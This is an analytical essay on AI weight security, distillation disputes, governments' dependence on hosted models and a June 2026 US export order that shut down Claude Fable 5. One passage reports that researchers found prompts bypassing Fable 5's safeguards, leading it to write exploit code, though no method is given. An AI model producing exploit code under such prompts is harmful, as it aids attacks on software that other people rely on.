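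*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, remains the usual reference for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
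| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and government help. Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view early in 2026. They expected better protection of buildings and hardware supply chains to take years, and noted that companies lack governments' secret intelligence about attackers. Some developers had by then committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly the third level, while others had made no public commitment.

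When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government. It did not claim to be safe from the most capable states. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Text answers to customers need little capacity, but weights are very large files. Copying 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 14 days at 10 megabits a second, which gives guards time to notice, but about three and a half hours at a gigabit a second. The limit does not prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

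A company's own staff may be the greater danger. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had spent about a year uploading confidential files on Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while working with companies in China. As far as the public case shows, the files contained no weights, but an employee with access to weights might be able to take them in a similar way.

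Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights, but this is only weak evidence that none had been stolen. A spy agency that stole weights would keep quiet, and the company it stole them from might too.

### What ten sites do to the odds

Each extra site that holds a complete copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. A developer might have copies in several of its own data centres, with two or three cloud companies, and on a government network. Suppose ten sites each have a 2% risk of theft in any year, independent of the others. The chance that all ten get through a year without a theft is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. Over three years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

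The 2% is invented, since nobody has a record of thefts from which to estimate it. The calculation still shows how a risk that looks tolerable at each site becomes serious across all of them. With three sites instead of ten, the three-year risk falls to about 17%.

The risks at the ten sites are probably not independent, because the sites probably run much of the same software and some of the same engineers may have access to several of them. Suppose half of each site's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share. Each year there is then a 1% chance of a theft that exploits the flaw at every site, and a further 1% chance of a separate theft at each site. Each site's annual risk is still about 2%, but the chance of at least one theft falls to about 11% in a year and 28% in three. If the true annual risk from the shared flaw is 10% rather than 1%, however, strengthening the sites one by one will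 hardly help.

The assumption of independence also ignores how thieves choose their targets. If nine sites are well defended, they will concentrate on the tenth, which may belong to a customer or cloud partner rather than the developer. A failed attempt can also teach them how to succeed next year, and if the developer detects an attempt, it may improve security everywhere. For most purposes the number of thefts doesn't matter, because a thief who has one complete copy gains nothing from another.

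### Distillation as a partial leak

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, through a process called distillation. The rival sends the stronger model many carefully chosen questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns only what the answers reveal, so it may copy the stronger model's programming ability well but its medical knowledge badly. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones.

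Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

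None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the allegations. Fortune (2026) reported on the dispute over what counts as ordinary industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, so its complaint is about false accounts and a lack of permission. Most of its evidence is in its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

Such a campaign is hard to stop partly because each account's use can look normal. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account. Spread over three months, that would be seven or eight a day, about what one might expect from an ordinary programmer. A limit on requests per account would not have caught it, so Anthropic had to find what the accounts had in common. VPN Central mentions network addresses and payment patterns among the clues.

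The companies' gains are harder to estimate. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would have given it 3.4 billion tokens. Moonshot says that, on top of the earlier K2's training, it trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 4,000 times as many. Claude therefore can't have supplied most of Kimi's training material. Good worked answers to hard problems can still improve a model far more per token than ordinary web pages, especially in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches the model how to use what it knows.

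The dispute grew after Moonshot launched K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to develop the model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Researchers consulted by Shen pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

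The dates favour Moonshot to some extent. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and Fable was offline for much of that time, so Moonshot could have used its answers late in K3's training but could hardly have built K3 on them. But denying that distillation explains K3's performance is narrower than denying that Moonshot distilled Claude at all, and it doesn't address the claim about 3.4 million exchanges in February.

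If the allegations are even partly true, distillation affects leverage more than the number of tokens alone would indicate. Moonshot publishes its weights, so any ability it obtained from Claude through false accounts would end up in a file that anyone could download, including governments that Anthropic refuses to serve. Anthropic's own weights and servers would still be secure, but its threat to cut off a customer would be weaker because the customer would have a better alternative to Claude.

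However, distillation leaves the copier more dependent on the developer than theft does. According to VPN Central, MiniMax redirected its questions to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. A company that needs each new Claude to improve its own model has to keep regaining access to Anthropic's service, and Anthropic can make that slower and more expensive by closing the company's accounts.

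## Estimating how dependent a government is on a hosted model

A ministry that loses access to a hosted model loses the difference in value between that model and whatever it uses instead, plus the cost of switching. This loss is the *L* in the inequality *pL* > *G*, and the quality of the developer's model is a poor guide to its size.

### Power as somebody else's dependence

Much of the reasoning comes from older work in sociology and economics. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so a description of a person or group as powerful should specify over whom. One party's power over the other equals the other's dependence on it. A customer depends more on a supplier if it badly wants what the supplier provides, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. An alternative reduces dependence less if switching to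 it is expensive.

Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other. The ministry's resistance is *G*, its gain from the forbidden use, and the most resistance the developer could overcome is *pL*.

Emerson also lists four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker party can come to want the thing less or find it elsewhere, so a ministry could hand some of the work back to clerks or install a second model. The weaker party can also give the stronger party a bigger stake in the relation or close off its alternatives, so the ministry could become the developer's most prestigious customer or agree with other governments to negotiate jointly. Emerson expected unequal relations to be unstable, because the use of power prompts the weaker party to try one of these. A developer whose threat succeeds should therefore expect the ministry to be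 better prepared the next time.

Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can interrupt trade has influence over any partner that the interruption would hurt. The harm depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and on how long and painful the adjustment would be. Hirschman added that trade creates groups inside the partner country that want it to continue. Similarly, a ministry's officials and contractors who have built their work around a model will argue for staying on good terms with its developer.

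A supplier's size is a poor guide to this kind of influence. Harvard University's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

In a preface to the 1980 edition, Hirschman wrote that his book had overlooked how a dependent country usually gives its dependence far more attention than the dominant country does, and so may work harder to escape it. This imbalance seems likely when a small government uses an American model, but less likely with the Pentagon, because any supplier will give the Pentagon close attention.

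### Why a hosted model has to be supplied again every day

A ministry that sends its benefit claims to a hosted model needs the developer's servers for every claim, whereas a ministry that downloads a model needs the developer only once. Similarly, a country that imports gas needs its supplier every winter, but a country that imports a turbine can keep running it after falling out with the maker, at least until it needs spare parts.

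Some of what a hosted model produces remains usable after access is cut off. If a ministry has used the model to write a program that checks claims by fixed rules, it keeps the program, whereas if it has the model read each claim, the work stops the same day. Two ministries could pay the same monthly bill and depend on the model to very different degrees, so an assessor should separate tasks that need the model every time from those whose output can be used without it.

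### A calculation over 24 months

Suppose a hosted model is worth *H* a month to the ministry and its substitute is worth *S*. During a transition of *m* months, while engineers connect the substitute and officials learn to use it, the ministry gets only *T* a month. Over a period of *N* months after a cut-off, the loss is

*L* = *m*(*H* − *T*) + (*N* − *m*)(*H* − *S*).

In this example, *N* = 24, *H* = 100, *S* = 80 and *T* = 40. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be thousands of euros.

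If the transition takes six months, the ministry loses 360 during the transition, at 60 a month, and another 360 over the remaining 18 months, at 20 a month, for a total of 720. If it has kept the substitute installed and tested, the transition might take half a month. The ministry then loses 30 during the transition and 470 afterwards, for a total of 500.

Suppose that a forbidden use, such as the list of protesters, is worth 300 to the minister and raises the chance of a cut-off by 50 percentage points. If the developer, its model and its resolve are the same for both ministries, the threat deters the unprepared ministry, whose expected loss is 360. The prepared ministry goes ahead because its expected loss is only 250.

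The result depends heavily on how good the substitute is. In this table the other numbers stay as they were, and the threat works wherever the expected loss is above 300.

| Monthly value of the substitute | Expected loss, six-month transition | Expected loss, substitute kept ready |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 15 |
| 90 | 270 | 133 |
| 80 | 360 | 250 |
| 70 | 450 | 368 |
| 60 | 540 | 485 |

The threat deters the unprepared ministry if the substitute is worth at least 13.4 a month less than the hosted model, and the prepared ministry only if the difference is at least 24.3. Preparation helps most when the substitute is good. Preparation cuts the expected loss from 180 to 15 if the substitute is worth 100, but hardly matters if the substitute is worth 60, because the ministry would only switch sooner to a poor model.

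Advance notice reduces the loss, as preparation does. If the developer must give three months' notice and the ministry uses that time to begin the transition, three months of disruption remain after the cut-off. The loss falls to 600 and the expected loss to 300, so the minister has no reason to prefer either course.

The gap may also close. If there is a point past which a better model no longer improves the ministry's work, and the substitute reaches it after a year, the unprepared ministry loses 360 in the transition and 120 in the six months after that, for a total of 480. Half of that is 240, so the threat still fails.

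A ministry would not spend much on a substitute just to be free to break the developer's terms. Having one would raise its expected gain from the forbidden use from zero, since it would otherwise obey, to 300 − 250 = 50, or about 2 a month. A substitute that costs more than this isn't worth keeping for that reason alone. But outages, price rises and commercial disputes are also good reasons to keep one, and the developer can hardly object to them. A ministry may install a substitute for those reasons and find some years later, under a different minister, that the developer's threat no longer deters it.

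Finally, the person who decides may not bear the loss. If the hosted model helps pay benefits faster, claimants bear much of the 720. A minister who counts only a third of it would put the loss at 240 and the expected loss at 120, far below the 300 to be gained. An assessor should therefore estimate the loss as the ruler would count it, which may be very little if the ruler doesn't need votes.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

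The first number to measure is *H* − *S*, the difference between the hosted model and the substitute. For a government that fears a second supplier might also cut it off, the safest substitute is an open-weight model. Researchers usually measure how many months such models are behind by finding how long ago a hosted model first reached the same score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and hosted models on 3 December, using an index that combines many tests. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

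Open-weight models' lag grows by a day each day until the next good release shortens it. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November and 93 days by early December. An average is therefore more useful for planning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Its earlier estimate was three months, so its figures don't show open-weight models steadily catching up.

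Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used data from 17 tests, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see, and found that open models' lag was about twice as long on the private tests. Open-weight models also seem to be further behind than average in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and a British government institute whose findings Semafor summarised in August in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

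| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Semafor | Hacking, British estimate | 4–7 months |

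All these comparisons use hosted models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer offers a government a better model than it sells to the public, that government's gap is larger than the table shows.

A lag in months still has to be converted into a loss of useful work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does part of this conversion. It estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The task length of hosted models was doubling every 5.5 months, and at that pace the lag means that hosted models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks of less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, similarly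 judge that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

The gap could therefore be close to zero for a ministry that checks benefit claims, each of which might take an official 20 minutes. It could be very large for a cyber-defence unit that gives a model a week's work at a time. Kimi's index score of 337 is 92% of Claude's 368, but that doesn't mean Kimi is worth 92% as much to a particular office. The ministry can find out more by running both models on its 500 old claims and working out what the additional errors would cost it.

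### What it takes to run one's own

Even if the weights are free, a government has to pay for the computers that run them. AMD's setup for Kimi K3 needed eight data-centre chips to handle at most 64 simultaneous requests. A ministry with 10,000 users, a tenth of them waiting for an answer at any moment, would need 16 such sets, or 128 chips, before allowing for breakdowns. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. If one in a hundred of them had a request running at the same time, the Pentagon would need 204 sets, or 1,632 chips. These figures may be too high, because a well-tuned installation could probably serve more than 64 requests at once.

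Estimates of dependence can easily leave out staff. Keeping one engineer on duty day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A ministry that runs its own model also needs people to secure the machines, test new versions and help users, all of which a hosted supplier does for many customers at once. If it has to recruit these people after a cut-off, its transition will take longer than if it only has to buy chips.

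A ministry with no secrets to protect could rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which is quicker than buying chips to run one itself. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

A government outside the United States and China may also depend on foreign computing power. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (February 2026), Froman estimates that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. A European ministry that replaces an American model with an open-weight one may well end up running it in an American cloud. Froman describes Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has a European board and staff and operates only on European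 soil, as perhaps the closest that America's allies will get to digital independence. A government that already owns enough chips is in a much stronger position, because the chips keep working after a dispute with the seller.

### Moving the software and the people

The length of the transition, *m*, depends mostly on what people have built around the model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, from March 2026, a source close to Palantir, the company through which the military used Claude, calls it "simple to swap out the models". But engineers have to disconnect each integration one at a time, and a replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing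 Microsoft Office takes many months.

The six months in the example above are therefore plausible for a military. The Pentagon allowed itself about that long when it ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days. An office whose staff only type questions into a web page would need far less time.

The same article explains why the ministry gets less from a substitute at first, even an equally good one. Each model makes its own kinds of mistake, and users learn by trial and error which answers to check. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss more of the new one's. Suppose both models get 2% of claims wrong, but officials caught 90% of the old model's errors and catch only half of the new one's. Out of 10,000 claims, the number of unnoticed errors rises from 20 to 100. Kahn worries that people may trust the machine too much in these early stages.

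The heaviest users lose the most time in a switch, because they have the most customised ways of working. If 10,000 officials each need 16 hours to relearn their routines, the total is 160,000 hours, or about 90 years of one person's work. A ministry can reduce this by having some of its staff use the standby model regularly. Installing the standby model without using it shortens only the engineers' part of the delay, not the officials'.

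### Reliance that nobody has listed

An agency may depend on a developer it has no contract with. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that American agencies also get Claude through Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock. An official who counts only the agency's contracts with Anthropic will therefore underestimate how much work would stop if Claude became unavailable. An agency that buys products from three sellers may also seem diversified when all three products rely on the same model.

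These three routes create different amounts of dependence. Bedrock offers many developers' models through one account, so an agency using it may find it easier to switch than one that buys directly. Copilot can use OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and Microsoft might replace one with the other without its customers doing anything. For Palantir, the source's remark about simple swaps suggests that replacing the model itself would be quick, but agencies have built long workflows on top of it.

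Code already written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives Anthropic little leverage over a government. Anthropic cannot switch off a finished program, and can withhold very little beyond help with maintaining it. Goodwin and Salem also worry about Claude Code because nobody can reliably identify the code it has written, and no developer of government software can check every component that came from somebody else. They conclude that a single company can destabilise some of the government's most critical functions. That doesn't follow for finished code, though the code is a serious problem for a government that wants to remove everything Anthropic has touched.

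A threat to withdraw a model also has little force if the government doesn't know it relies on that model. A minister who doesn't know that the tax office's software runs on Claude won't fear losing it. A cut-off would still harm the office, but the prospect of one wouldn't have influenced anyone beforehand. Once the government has listed the model behind every product, the company that hosts that model, and the model the product would fall back on, the minister can judge how serious the threat is and start to reduce it.

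### Did the Pentagon already have enough alternatives?

In early March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sanders and Schneier argued in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that the department had plenty of options. They wrote that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google perform about equally well and overtake one another every few months. Users prefer the best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. Even if every large company refused to supply it, they argued, the Pentagon could fall back on the dozens of open-weight models it had already deployed.

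If they are right that rival hosted models are practically tied, the substitute in the 24-month example is worth 100 and the entire loss comes from the transition. The loss is 360 for an unprepared department and 30 for a prepared one. This supports their view for a department with several models installed, but much less for one that has only Claude on its secret networks.

The Pentagon seems to have been closer to the second position. In February, a senior official threatening to drop Anthropic conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The concession is more credible because the official had an incentive to make the replacement sound easy.

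The figure of six in ten also fits some uses better than others. People who compare two answers to one question may hardly notice a difference that adds up over a long task. If a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task in about 61% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in about 36%.

The number of open-weight models is a poor guide to what they could replace. Dozens of small models that sort documents or translate messages can't together do Claude's work. Even a good open-weight substitute causes a continuing loss if it is weaker. If the gap in quality causes a loss of 20 a month, the total over 24 months is 480, even if the transition itself causes none. Sanders and Schneier are right that no company could have deprived the Pentagon of AI, but a developer can have leverage over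 a customer that would only be worse off without its model.

### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon soon sought more suppliers for its classified networks. On 1 May, Martin reported agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, under which the department would use their technology for "lawful operational use". TechSpot also lists Oracle, bringing the total to eight.

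Emerson would have predicted this. Anthropic had tried to hold a powerful customer to its terms, and the customer cultivated alternatives. In the calculation, the agreements should reduce *m* more than anything else, but only if the department puts several models through its security reviews and has its people use them, because signing an agreement doesn't by itself shorten the transition.

The eight companies that signed with the department are not fully independent suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the clouds in which the models run, as TechSpot points out, so two models from different developers may stop at the same time if they share a cloud. Nvidia has also invested in Reflection. Several of the companies have said that their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If they all meant this and could enforce it, having more suppliers would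 protect the Pentagon against a price rise or an outage, but not against a refusal to allow these two uses.

If suppliers decide separately, it is much less likely that all of them will refuse than that a particular one will. With three suppliers that each have a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is 0.3³, or about 3%. Competition for the contracts lowers that chance, since a supplier that refuses alone mostly gives business to its rivals. Pressure from staff or the public would raise it, because such pressure tends to affect several suppliers at once.

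Nvidia and Reflection could give the department a static copy of a model, which another hosted supplier would not. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which engineers can inspect and adapt and which are meant for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection had nothing to deliver yet. Even a weak static copy caps what the department could lose if all its hosted suppliers refused service at once.

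### American companies and Chinese weights

Companies have been making the same choice for less political reasons. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. The firms told the committees that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and the committees found that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

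The chairmen see this as the beginning of a dangerous dependence. They compare it to American carriers' use of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that replacing it can take months. They also warn that Chinese licences are becoming stricter and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

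Most of these costs don't give Alibaba or Beijing leverage over a company that already has the weights. Airbnb would pay to replace the model only if it decided to, or if somebody with authority over Airbnb required it to. A restriction on future models would matter more, although Airbnb could keep its old copy while it looked for another model. The chairmen's separate concern that a model may have hidden flaws or political bias remains even if the developer can never access the copy again.

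They also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, particularly in hacking. Their main evidence is that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had considered too dangerous for general release. That five-month gap is close to the six-to-seven-month lag Barry found in October, so the evidence is stronger that the lag has become dangerous than that it has disappeared.

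*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American programme to build open-weight models, an inventory of the AI in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work among the report's 12 recommendations. The ban would make the federal government more dependent on American developers. Its best open-weight substitute would be Amazon's Ergo, with a lag of 177 days, instead of Kimi, with a lag of 93. If an agency loses 10 a month from a three-month lag and 20 a month from a six-month lag, its expected loss in the 24-month example rises from 270 to 360, which is enough to make a threat succeed that would otherwise have failed. This would matter only if the other American hosts also refused to serve the agency. An American open-weight programme would reduce the government's dependence, since agencies could run each good model it released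 without anyone's permission.

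## Who can give orders to the developer

A government with legal power over the developer can order it to stop serving users it wants to keep, or to go on serving users it wants to drop. A developer is more useful to such a government if it can cut off its users easily. The calculations so far leave out this possibility and treat the choice of whom to cut off as the developer's own.

A host state is one whose law binds the developer or where the servers are located. For most Americans who use Claude, the United States meets both conditions. If an American company serves a model from a data centre in Frankfurt, the United States and Germany are both host states, and they may give the company contradictory orders.

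### Three kinds of ruler

| Ruler | Whom the ruler can compel | Main means | What is hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of the developer's own country | The company, its staff and its cloud partners | Export controls, emergency production law, court orders, seizure | Skilled work from unwilling staff |
| Foreign government using the model from abroad | Few people, unless the company has staff or assets in the country | Contract claims, fines, bans from its market | Continued service |
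| Government with the servers on its soil | The data centre's operator and local staff | Court orders, threats of prosecution, seizure | Updates, and decryption keys kept abroad |

The developer's own government can use export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make it stop serving someone. It can also use emergency production law to make the developer continue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president make companies put government orders first, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. Courts can order a company to keep serving a customer during a dispute, or to hand over records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers may have to hand over data they control even if they store it in another country.

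A government that uses the model from abroad can sue the developer for breach of contract or bar it from its market, but it has no control over the servers. It depends on both the developer and the developer's government, either of which can end the service.

If the servers are on a government's own soil, its police can enter the data centre. If a server is switched off, its weights are encrypted and the key is abroad, the police get only the chips. If the server is running, they might make the operator keep it going, or try a physical attack such as TEE.fail. The developer has to withdraw the keys or delete the weights before the police cut its connection. A successful seizure gives the government a static copy of the model, but even if it fails, the government still has the chips and can run an open-weight model on them.

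A government can also threaten a developer's local employees, which attracts less attention than a raid. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their Russian stores after officials, according to press reports, threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in the country. A developer can avoid having employees where its servers are, but somebody has to maintain the machines, and officials could threaten that person instead.

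### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber-defence. At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

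The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models but barred other people, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address in Ohio doesn't show the user's nationality, and a company's single API key may serve thousands of employees in a dozen countries. Even a check that stopped 99.9% of foreigners would have let 100,000 through if 100 million had tried to use the models. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

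Amazon's cloud division said late that night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Using Fable 5 through an Amazon data centre in Europe therefore did not protect customers from the cut-off. The request suggests that a developer can quickly cut off access through a cloud partner when the developer, the partner and their government all want it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the government opposed the cut-off.

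### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later said Amazon researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration publicly blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's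 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. The company objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new leading models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A person close to the company told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

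Anthropic documented its technical case better than the government, which published no evidence of its own. Anthropic named the weaker models that had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But reproducing one demonstration on weaker models doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards would have stopped a later, more serious attempt. Anthropic had also helped create the alarm by describing the Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

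The order received little internal review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed it and that none needed to. Kessler said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing such risks. By Anthropic's account, researchers at that centre tested both the original and the strengthened safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied, although they may have reached that view after the order was issued.

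### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that Anthropic's safeguards justified giving "certain trusted partners" access to Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For four days, these government-approved organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public still had no access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

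Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners, including foreign ones.

Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as his reasons for lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter offers Anthropic no criteria, notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane had represented a customer that sued the government,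 but the passages it quotes support its criticism.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to send them its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to set aside computing power for their research. The promises about reporting matter particularly to a foreign ministry, because if Anthropic's classifiers flag the ministry's account, the American government may learn what the ministry was doing. The host state can use what the developer knows about its users, as well as the developer's power to cut them off.

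### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department sends these "is-informed" letters privately and has often used them to stop sales of chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied the order to all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

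It is harder to say what Anthropic would be exporting. Model weights fit the rules fairly well, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with them directly may well be receiving controlled technology, but an ordinary user receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares such use to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

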